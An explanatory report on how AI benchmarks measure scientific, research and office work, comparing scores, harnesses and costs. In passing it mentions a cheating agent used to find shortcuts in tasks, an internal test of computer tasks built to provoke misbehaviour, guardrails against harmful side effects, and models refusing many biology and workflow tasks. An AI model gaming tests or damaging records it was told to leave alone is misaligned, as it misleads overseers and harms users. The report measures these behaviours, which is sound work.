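Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 has 70 tasks that researchers took from their own work. In one, the agent gets satellite images of 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet and must follow an expert's written protocol to classify how each lake drained. In another, it analyses images of tumour tissue to find how far immune cells have moved into the tumours of patients who did and didn't respond to a drug. Some of the mathematics tasks require a proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

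As on the original Terminal-Bench, automatic tests grade each result, which may be a data file, a simulation or a proof. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, reviewers also run an agent that tries to cheat, to check tasks for shortcuts. The Terminal-Bench team received 920 proposals but accepted only 70 finished tasks, partly because few scientific problems are both hard for current agents and specified well enough to grade.

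When the benchmark was released in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 with 21.4%. Within weeks, Anthropic reported 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The Snorkel AI leaderboard gives Astra 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%, with standard errors of about three points, so the jump does not depend on developers' own testing. But it gives Fable 5.1 only 40%. Zeeb notes that Anthropic's results for two earlier models matched the public leaderboard to within noise, which makes it hard to attribute the 12-point gap for Fable 5.1 to a generally easier set-up at Anthropic.

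According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scores nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. The leaderboard's run of GPT-6 Astra cost $4,997 for 210 attempts, or about $24 each.

These tasks cover much more of an investigation than an exam question does. The agent has to look at data, choose methods, write code and notice when a result makes no sense. But a scientist has already decided what to find out and collected the data. The Terminal-Bench team intends this division of labour, with agents taking over long technical workflows so that scientists have more time to define questions, form hypotheses and interpret results.

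A few other tests cover more of the beginning or end of a research project. In the Vals Science Index, a model interprets real biological data and runs experiments on a simulated system to infer how it works, so it has some choice about what to measure. GPT-6.2 Astra set a new high score on this index. One section of AstaBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, requires an agent to turn a research idea into working code. In AstaBench's first results, the best agent scored about 53% overall, and agents did reasonably well at searching the literature and running code but much worse at completing research from end to end (Ai2, 2026).

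### Biology and chemistry

GeneBench-Pro uses simulated biological data because answers based on real data are hard to grade fairly. Two competent analysts may choose different cut-offs for discarding bad samples and reach different numbers, and a benchmark with one accepted answer would wrongly fail one of them. The benchmark's developers write the program that generates each dataset, so they know what a sound analysis should recover. They adjust the data until all reasonable choices give a result within the accepted range and plausible mistakes give one clearly outside it.

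OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes 129 problems, mostly in genetics. For each problem, the agent receives messy data files, a brief account of the experiment and a quantity to estimate, but no instructions on method. Suppose it has to estimate how strongly a gene variant raises the risk of a disease, and some samples carry the wrong ancestry label. An agent that immediately fits a standard model will get a plausible but wrong number. It has to notice that the labels conflict with the genetic data and correct or remove those samples before fitting the model. The grader compares the final number with the known target and gives no partial credit for correct steps that follow an early mistake.

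Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems and estimated that a typical one would take a specialist 20 to 40 hours. At $200 an hour, that would cost $4,000 to $8,000, compared with a few dollars for an AI attempt. This comparison overstates the models' cost advantage, because most of their attempts fail and someone has to identify the failures.

In *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), the scores of OpenAI's models rose slowly from 4.9% for GPT-5.2 to 8.9% for GPT-5.4 and 12.0% for GPT-5.5, then quickly to 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 16.0%. In June 2026, OpenAI thought models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, but in September GPT-6 Astra scored 37.1%.

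Li and Ho also read the models' reasoning to see where the models went wrong. Models often noticed the warning sign in the data but continued with the original analysis. Stronger models were only a little better at noticing such signs but much better at changing their analysis in response. One outside reviewer, the data scientist Lex Flagel, thought most agents failed on irregularities such as swapped labels because they were not cautious enough about the data.

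LifeSciBench covers more of a life scientist's job. OpenAI built it with outside experts, and Aesop Academy (2026) lists its six categories: evidence handling, analysis, design and optimisation, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, and translation and communication. MedChemBench is an internal OpenAI test of medicinal chemistry, the design of drug molecules. In June, GPT-5.5 scored 25.1% on it, and GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for drug discovery and biology, scored 27.5%. By September, OpenAI had reported 47.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49.3% for GPT-6 Astra. If the test stayed the same, both of these general models scored far higher than the specialised model within three months.

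These three tests cannot show how Astra compares with the strongest Claude models. OpenAI left out Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 because they refuse most of the questions. Biology useful for medicine often overlaps with biology useful for weapons, and Anthropic's safeguards block much of both.

### AI research

Machine learning is easier to test than most sciences because an experiment can run inside the benchmark. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours and one high-end graphics processor to train a small language model that has had only its basic training. The agent tries to improve the model's score on a particular test, for example in mathematics or coding, and the grader then runs the trained model on that test. In the first results, from early 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the versions trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%, though the developers had far more time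 and computing power. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

Vals AI's RSI (recursive self-improvement) Index has five tasks in which an agent does research and development on language models without help. Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI systems could build better AI systems, which would then do the same. Claude Fable 5.1 took the lead in September with 35.03%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 32.10%, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 did better on four of the five tasks and cost about a fifth less to run. With so few tasks, the result on a single one can change the index considerably.

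A high score on either test would mean that an agent can improve a metric someone else chose, under a fixed budget. Such work is a large part of daily work at an AI company. The score would not show whether the agent can decide which metric is worth improving or abandon an approach that everyone else is using.

### Why one score rose 42 points and another 0.4

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra shows how unevenly the tests moved between one model and the next:

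| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% | +42.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 83.0% | 97.6% | +14.6 |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% | +4.8 |
| MedChemBench | 47.4% | 49.3% | +1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% | +1.4 |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | +0.4 |

Scores on FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond were already close to the maximum, while scores on the three biology and chemistry tests were well below it but hardly changed. Even the 4.8-point change on GeneBench Pro may be overstated, because OpenAI's June and September figures for Sol differ by 3.6 points.

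Astra did much better than Sol on the 19 life sciences tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, where the Snorkel AI leaderboard has Sol at 17.5% and Astra at 59.6%. Astra may still know little more biology than Sol, but that can't be the whole explanation for its results in biology. Those 19 tasks come with data files, and an agent can get a long way by computing. Medicinal chemists also rely on experience of how molecules behave in the body, which an agent can't work out without the relevant data. Missing knowledge is therefore a better explanation for the results on MedChemBench, and perhaps on parts of LifeSciBench, than for those in biology in general.

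Grading could also hide progress. Automatic tests can check a simulation, but they probably can't check whether a scientist has communicated a result well. That requires judgement, and a judge who gives similar marks to adequate and excellent work would understate the difference between two models. This might explain some of the standstill on LifeSciBench, but it doesn't explain the small gain on GeneBench Pro, which grades against a fixed number.

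OpenAI emphasises computer use, saying that Astra can work directly in specialised scientific software. But Astra scored only seven points higher than Sol on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It gained almost 21 points over Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists mostly of non-scientific command-line work. That is roughly half its gain on Terminal-Bench-Science, though points on different tests are not strictly equivalent.

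Some of the rest may come from how the Terminal-Bench team chose its tasks. The team calibrated them to be hard for the strongest models of the time, Opus 5 and Sol, so those two models scored low by design. A new model with different weaknesses would look better even if it were no better overall. This effect is probably small, because Fable 5, which the team did not use for calibration, scored no higher than Sol. The tasks therefore seem to have been hard for all models of that generation.

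The remaining explanation is targeted training. Developers often improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Tasks with automatic tests suit this method because millions of attempts can be graded. When the Terminal-Bench team first called for scientific tasks, it credited the original benchmark with "defining what leading labs measure and optimize for" and wanted the same for science. Contributors worked on the tasks in public, and Harbor's *Terminal-Bench Science* lists all 70 as public. Anthropic's scores also jumped within weeks of the release, with Opus 5.5 more than doubling the score of Opus 5. None of this proves that any company trained on these tasks, and Astra came out soon after the benchmark, which left little time to do so. Training on similar work seems likely, and the gain would then be real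 but apply to a narrower range of work than the score suggests.

GeneBench Pro is the best check on how narrow Astra's improvement is. Like Terminal-Bench-Science, it puts an agent in a workspace with scientific data and grades the result automatically, yet Astra barely improved on it. The main difference is that Terminal-Bench-Science tasks set out the goal in detail, sometimes with a written protocol, while GeneBench Pro tasks name a quantity and leave the agent to choose the method. Astra most likely became much better at carrying out a difficult analysis that someone has specified, but only slightly better at deciding what the analysis should be. A laboratory with well-defined pipelines could therefore expect a large benefit from switching to Astra, while a team that mostly needs advice on which compound to make next might notice no difference.

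This pattern may not last. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the GeneBench Pro score more than doubled, and the MedChemBench score seems to have risen by about 22 points. Different skills improve in different releases, so two neighbouring models are too few to show that performance in biology has reached a limit.

### Problems that nobody had solved

All of these benchmarks require a known answer, or at least a way to recognise one, before the test begins. Open problems have no known answer, and models have begun to solve some of them.

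When it launched Astra, OpenAI published two results about the gaps between prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that divide only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, but mathematicians suspect that pairs 2 apart, such as 29 and 31, never run out. Nobody had proved this, so mathematicians tried to prove the same for larger gaps. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. In the second result, about unusually large gaps, Astra improved a term in a bound that had stood for more than 80 years.

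In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, a function closely tied to the distribution of the primes, lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood family. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions that the proof came via Claude and is written in Lean. Lean's checker would not accept a proof because of a lucky guess at a number, whereas such a guess can earn a point on FrontierMath.

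Results like these avoid several weaknesses of benchmarks. A model can't have memorised a proof that did not exist. The results don't depend on an answer key that might be wrong, and the problem was known to be hard because generations of mathematicians had failed to solve it. Open problems also have no maximum score. Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 leaves only one problem unsolved, while the bound of 186 is still far from 2. The answer is also valuable in itself, unlike the 190 or so correct answers behind a score on GPQA Diamond.

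A solved problem, though, doesn't show how often a model fails, whereas Astra's score on Terminal-Bench-Science includes every failure. A company that announces a theorem usually doesn't list the problems its model worked on for weeks without progress, so readers can't tell whether success was typical or rare. It is also unclear how much the model contributed. OpenAI writes that Astra "helped establish" the bound of 186, which could mean anything from checking a calculation to finding the central idea. OpenAI released an abridged record of the model's reasoning, from which specialists can form some view of its contribution.

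Laboratory experiments can measure what share of a model's attempts succeed. Claude Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 chosen targets, and two outside organisations made and tested them. Zeeb reports that almost half of the designs worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. This success rate is better evidence of usefulness than one spectacular protein would be, but measuring it required laboratory work that the model did not do.

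People also chose the problems. Mathematics is unusual in having a stock of famous questions, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that mathematicians agree are worth answering. Most scientists have to find a question that is important, unanswered and within reach, and there is much less evidence that models can do this well. TasteVal is meant to measure "research taste" in experiments, and GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that it tests how well models design experiments more than how well they choose them, and that some answers may have leaked.

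Agents did less well in a test, described by R&D World, that gave each of them six days and $3,000 to carry out a complete research project of its own. They reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject".

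## Benchmarks of professional knowledge work

Much office work produces a document that someone else has to use, such as a budget, a legal memo or a slide deck. Many benchmarks of such work rely on judges to compare two pieces of work or mark one against a rubric.

### Comparing models with experts

OpenAI's *GDPval*, named after gross domestic product (GDP), covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those whose work is mostly digital. Workers in the 44 occupations, who include lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

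OpenAI then hired people from these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to turn their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that the expert produced. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one example, in which an audio technician on tour with a band has to draw a one-page plan of the stage showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor speaker, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The request specifies that the drummer's monitor goes at the ten o'clock position and that the bass player also brings an accordion.

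Reviewers checked each task about five times before OpenAI accepted it. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220. An expert needs about seven hours for a typical task, and a few take weeks.

To grade a model, an expert reads the request and ranks the unlabelled deliverables, one of which is by another expert in the same occupation. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

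In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues' *GDPval* poster later updated the top figure to roughly 74%. Less than a year after the first results, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 37 points above the original top score, along with 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

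These percentages include ties and depend on the judgment of human experts, who agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine tasks that GPT-5 had lost. Of their ratings, 23% favoured the model, about half called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's, and 29% called it bad or catastrophic. About 3% of ratings were catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The model's losing work was therefore usually still usable, but a small share of it could have done serious harm.

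Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save an expert who checks its work and redoes the task if the work is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

An expert could have GPT-5 attempt a task, review the result, and do the task alone if the model's work isn't better than a human's. On the public tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and its work was better than the human's 39.0% of the time, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert would work only 1.12 times as fast as without the model, although GPT-5 by itself was 90 times as fast as a person.

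Better models raise w, but experts still have to review the work. If the model's work were always good enough, the task would still take about 114 minutes, which is 3.6 times as fast as working alone. To save more time than that, experts would have to check less or check faster.

### GDPval-AA and Elo ratings

GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, uses the 220 public tasks but replaces the human graders with models. Each model being tested works as an agent in a harness called Stirrup, where it can run code, search the web, open pages and view images. It has up to 250 turns, each made up of one message and its tool calls.

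An AI judge then receives the request, the reference files and two models' work, labelled A and B at random, and decides which work is better. The first version used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis now draws each judge from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, so that the ranking does not depend on one model's preferences.

The output is an Elo rating, a kind of score originally devised for chess players. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one model's work will beat the other's, with a tie counting as half a win:

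expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

*AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 1932 in June 2026. On the same scale, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769. Under the standard Elo formula, Fable 5's 42-point lead over Opus 4.8 corresponds to an expected win rate of 56%, and its 163-point lead over GPT-5.5 corresponds to 72%.

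The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would leave its predictions unchanged. Artificial Analysis therefore has to fix the scale by choosing a reference point. The original scale put GPT-5 at medium effort at 1000. The ratings don't show how the models compare with professionals, because Fable 5 could score 56% against Opus 4.8 whether both models wrote worse reports than a trainee or better ones than a senior partner. Measuring that would require including professionals' work in the same comparisons.

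In version 2, Artificial Analysis set human experts' work at 1000 on the scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 1818 for Fable 5, 1638 for Opus 4.8 and 1531 for GPT-5.5. Under the scale's formula, GPT-5.5 should beat the experts more than 95% of the time. OpenAI's figure for the same model is lower, at 84.9%, even though it counts every tie as a win.

Several things could explain the difference. GPT-5.5 may have done better work in Stirrup than in OpenAI's set-up, and the formula may be inaccurate for gaps as large as 531 points. The model judges may also favour the way models write. OpenAI's own experimental grading model agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts, but a grader with that level of agreement can still consistently favour one side. Until human graders repeat the comparison under the same conditions, the OpenAI figure is the better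 guide to how GPT-5.5 compares with professionals.

The current version, 2.1, fixes its scale by setting the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 instead of using people, and its ratings are not comparable with earlier ones. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively level. Opus 5.5's rating means that it should beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 82% of the time, but does not show how it compares with professionals such as accountants or lawyers.

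### What the human baseline was allowed to use

Even when people do take part, the result depends on who they are and what help they have. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, for example, the medical diagnosis system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%.

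These physicians could consult reference materials. In Microsoft's first report on the system, in 2025, the physicians could not use search engines or other outside sources, and they diagnosed only 20% of the journal's cases correctly. The two studies may differ in other ways, so access to references may not explain the whole rise from 20% to 36%. But part of MAI-DxO's fourfold advantage in the first report came from denying physicians those references, so that figure alone overstates its advantage over doctors who can use them.

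The choice of cases also matters, because the journal publishes unusual and instructive ones that a generalist would often refer to a specialist. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%, which narrows the gap from 47 points to 33. That lead is still large, but it is over a single generalist, and the study does not show how the system would compare with a hospital where the generalist can call a neurologist.

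GDPval's comparison favours the human more than the diagnostic one does, because its experts built the tasks from their own jobs, while the physicians faced diseases they might never have seen. Matching an expert on GDPval is therefore harder in this respect, although most GDPval tasks are much more routine than a diagnostic puzzle.

### Computer use and longer projects

A GDPval task is mostly a matter of reading some files and producing a new one. Other benchmarks test whether models can operate business software or keep a longer project on track. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes three of them:

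| Model | OSWorld 2.0 | AutomationBench | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 41.4% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 18.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 31.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 17.4% | 48.7% |

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well models operate a computer through its screen. It succeeded OSWorld-Verified, on which the top models had little room left to improve. R&D World (2026) lists OSWorld-Verified scores of 85.0% for Claude Mythos 5, 83.4% for Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. On the new version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives 54.8% for Opus 4.8 and 47.5% for GPT-5.5. The figures in the table above include partial credit and are for a set of tasks that work without internet access.

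OpenAI estimates from simulations that Astra takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld task and Sol about 75. An office worker waiting for the result might care more about that difference than about the seven-point difference in score.

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. The benchmark's tasks run across simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. An agent might have to find overdue invoices in a spreadsheet, email each customer and record the email in the sales database. The agent sends commands directly to the applications without using their screens, and a program then checks the final state of every application.

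OpenAI's figures for AutomationBench are 18.1% for Sol in July 2026 and 41.4% for Astra in September. The gain was much smaller on Artificial Analysis' own version, AutomationBench-AA, for which *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 60% for Sol and 69% for Astra. The two versions use different tasks, but the difference in scoring probably explains more of the discrepancy. Artificial Analysis gives credit for each objective an agent completes, while OpenAI's figures appear to count only tasks completed in full.

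Scoring only full completion exaggerates differences in reliability. Suppose every task had five independent objectives. An agent that completed each objective 71% of the time would finish the whole task 18% of the time, and one that completed each objective 84% of the time would finish it 42% of the time. A gain of 13 points per objective would more than double the score. The full-completion rate is the more useful figure for a workflow that runs unattended, but partial progress has value if a clerk checks the agent's work and fills in what is missing.

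Agents' Last Exam covers long professional workflows in 55 fields. OpenAI's scores on it have risen from 46.9% for GPT-5.5 to 53.6% for Sol and 59.3% for Astra. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 50.3%, only 3.3 points below Sol, although it costs a fifth as much per token. Claude Fable 5's score is harder to interpret, partly because the model refused some tasks.

APEX-Agents, from Mercor, focuses on investment banking, management consulting and law. The agent works in a simulated office with files and several applications, and must find the tools it needs before using them. Artificial Analysis runs 452 of the 480 public tasks three times each. A model judge reads the agent's answer, inspects every file it changed and passes the attempt only if it meets every item in the rubric. When Mercor released the benchmark in January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash (now several generations old), passed 24%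 of tasks.

Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase to resemble a consulting project. It has 91 tasks in four business scenarios. Each scenario runs over several weeks and comes with thousands of files, including chat logs, interview transcripts, spreadsheets and board papers. Judges first check each deliverable against a rubric, which Artificial Analysis says covers requirements hidden across the source files as well as those in the instructions. They then compare pairs of deliverables, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis combines all three results into one Elo rating.

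Astra's rating was about 90 points above Sol's, which predicts that it would win about 63% of comparisons. Its analysis improved and it met more of the rubric, but its presentation got worse. On GDPval-AA, Astra fell about 45 points below Sol. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took only 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. A model that stops early has less time to check its page layout, and GDPval-AA's judges see each document as an image as well as text. Weaker presentation could therefore explain both results. Astra might suit a firm that wants sound analysis and has its own designers better than one that sends the model's slides straight to clients.

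The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients in fields such as architecture, video and game development. The freelancers took about 29 hours per project on average. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version in place of the freelancer's.

In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 for 1.7%. GPT-5's win rate on GDPval was 39.0% at about the same time. Both tests use real professional work and human judges, so most of the difference must come from the projects, which are longer and more often involve 3D models, animation or sound. These results predate Claude Opus 4.5 and every later model covered here, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do.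 But the gap between the two tests shows that a headline such as "AI matches experts on half of tasks" depends heavily on which tasks the builders collected.

### Vague requests, other people and consequences

The most common objection to these benchmarks is that they leave out what makes professional work hard, so a model might score well and still do the job poorly. Epoch AI describes GDPval as a test of "well-specified tasks", whereas an employee often receives a vague request and has to find out what the manager wants. Employees also have to work with colleagues, and a mistake can cost their employer money or clients.

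Patwardhan and colleagues tested the first part of this objection themselves. They shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models also won less often on longer tasks than on those that take an expert under two hours. The objection was therefore correct in 2025, and GDPval's ordinary scores overstated how well models would handle a less careful request.

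AA-Briefcase is a harder test of the same ability, because an agent has to search thousands of files for some of the requirements. Astra's improvement on it suggests that models are getting better at recovering missing context that is written down somewhere. It is still unclear how good they are at this, because Artificial Analysis scores models relative to GPT-5.5, which it sets at 1000, and does not rate any human consultants.

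Often the missing information is not in any file, and an employee would ask someone for it. Agents in GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase cannot ask, and are instructed to make assumptions and record them. The MAI-DxO study does require questions, but the answers come from a simulated patient record and are truthful. A client with something to hide might not answer truthfully.

A few benchmarks include another person, played by a model. In τ²-Bench Telecom, from the software company Sierra, an agent helps a customer whose phone has stopped working. The agent has to talk the customer through some of the steps because it cannot do them itself, and it succeeds only if the phone works at the end. Artificial Analysis replaced this test with a similar one about banking, and in September 2026 it replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA, in which the agent works alone. Artificial Analysis's main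 index now has no test of working with another person. Published scores therefore give little evidence of how well models negotiate, delegate or explain bad news to a client.

Benchmark builders have done more to account for the harm an agent can cause. AutomationBench-AA has guardrails, which are conditions that are true at the start of a task and that the agent must not break. For example, it must leave other customers' records alone. An agent that breaks a guardrail scores zero for the whole task, however many objectives it completed. Astra's 69% therefore includes a penalty for harmful side effects.

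OpenAI also has an internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Sol caused bad outcomes in 22.0% of them, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5% and Astra in 2.4%. A drop of that size would matter more to many employers than a few extra points on OSWorld.

It is hard to decide which errors a benchmark of legal work should penalize. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, found that experts choosing between two thorough answers cared most about whether either contained made-up facts. Artificial Analysis's version of the company's benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, therefore gives zero to any deliverable with a serious claim that the case documents contradict or do not support. Judges have fined lawyers for citing invented precedents, but the check does not cover citations of statutes or earlier court decisions. A brief that invents a precedent could still get full marks if it met the rubric.

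In a real job, mistakes also affect later work. AA-Briefcase comes closest to measuring this, because its tasks follow one another over several simulated weeks. But the agent does each task in a separate run, without its own earlier submissions. For later weeks, Artificial Analysis may supply standard versions of the earlier work, which makes the comparison fair because every model starts from the same point. An agent that misjudges the market in week one can therefore start week three with a sound analysis, while a consultant would have to discover the mistake or build on it.

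## How test conditions change a score

Anyone who runs a benchmark has to choose a harness, an effort setting, a way of counting refusals and a version of the tasks. Each choice can change the same model's score, sometimes by more than 30 points.

### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in simple puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal, so the agent has to work out how to win by trying things and noticing what changes. The score reflects how many actions the agent needs compared with people who played the same games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

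The harnesses differ in what information they carry forward. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when a conversation grows long, it uses compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary.

OpenAI had identified both settings in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted Sol's reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. If it worked out on one move that a red block opened a door and didn't write that down, it had to work it out again on the next move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost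 the record of its moves too. With both settings changed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at every effort setting and published the cost of each run:

| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
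|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The difference in effort settings explains almost none of the gap between the two headline scores. At max effort, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7% there. There should be little private reasoning to preserve then, so compaction may account for most of the gain. Higher effort also made most runs cheaper, probably because more reasoning helps the model finish a game in fewer moves.

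OpenAI recommends testing its models with the settings it uses in its own products, because that is how it trains them to work and how customers use them. ARC Prize argues that its standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed under those conditions, and it values one simple interface for every company's models. It now publishes scores from both setups.

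Both positions are reasonable. The 99.9% is relevant to a developer who wants to know what Astra can do through OpenAI's API, while the 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other models. OpenAI's launch table puts the 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, neither of which used the Provider Adapter. A footnote mentions the changed settings. The technology news site TNW repeated the comparison with Sol and later corrected it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like result, which is still a large improvement. The finding that Astra needed fewer actions than people on 96% of levels also comes from testing with the Provider Adapter.

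Other harnesses have raised Opus 5's score just as far. Strands Agents reports that its harness, which includes tools for running commands and searching files, raised the score from 30.16% to 99.95%. According to TNW, Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. A near-perfect score with a good harness therefore no longer sets Astra apart from Opus 5. These scores measure the model and its tools together, and the human players had no such tools.

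On other benchmarks, the harness makes little difference. Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 59% and Sol at 40% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with the simple harness it uses for its main index. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the models scored 56% and 37%. Each model's three-point drop equals about two of the benchmark's 66 tasks and could be chance. Astra leads by 19 points with either harness. A harness probably matters most when it doesn't provide something the task depends on, such as memory in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness.

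### Effort, time and money

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks, with 65 points. It cost an average of $26.54 per task, the highest of 73 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The model took 44.1 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for similar models.

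Artificial Analysis calculates the cost from the tokens a model uses and the developer's prices, and weights each benchmark as in the index. Fable 5.2 read about 100 tokens for every token it wrote, because an agent's harness resends the growing record of the agent's work at each step. Developers charge less for text that the model has already processed, and this discount greatly affects the cost. Anthropic cut its price for such text by 75% when it released Fable 5.1, which saved about $1.40 per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Fable 5.1 still cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens.

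Artificial Analysis plots score against cost, with a separate point for each model at each effort setting. A point is on the frontier if no other point has at least the same score at a lower cost. A buyer with a fixed budget can choose the most expensive frontier point within that budget.

In September 2026, all of Astra's effort settings were on the frontier, from $0.82 per task at low effort to $3.26 at max. Astra and Fable 5.1 shared the top score of 53 points at max effort, but Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task. For a budget of 25 cents per task, the best choice was GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which scored 42 points in the results from Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra cost $1.40 per task for the same score.

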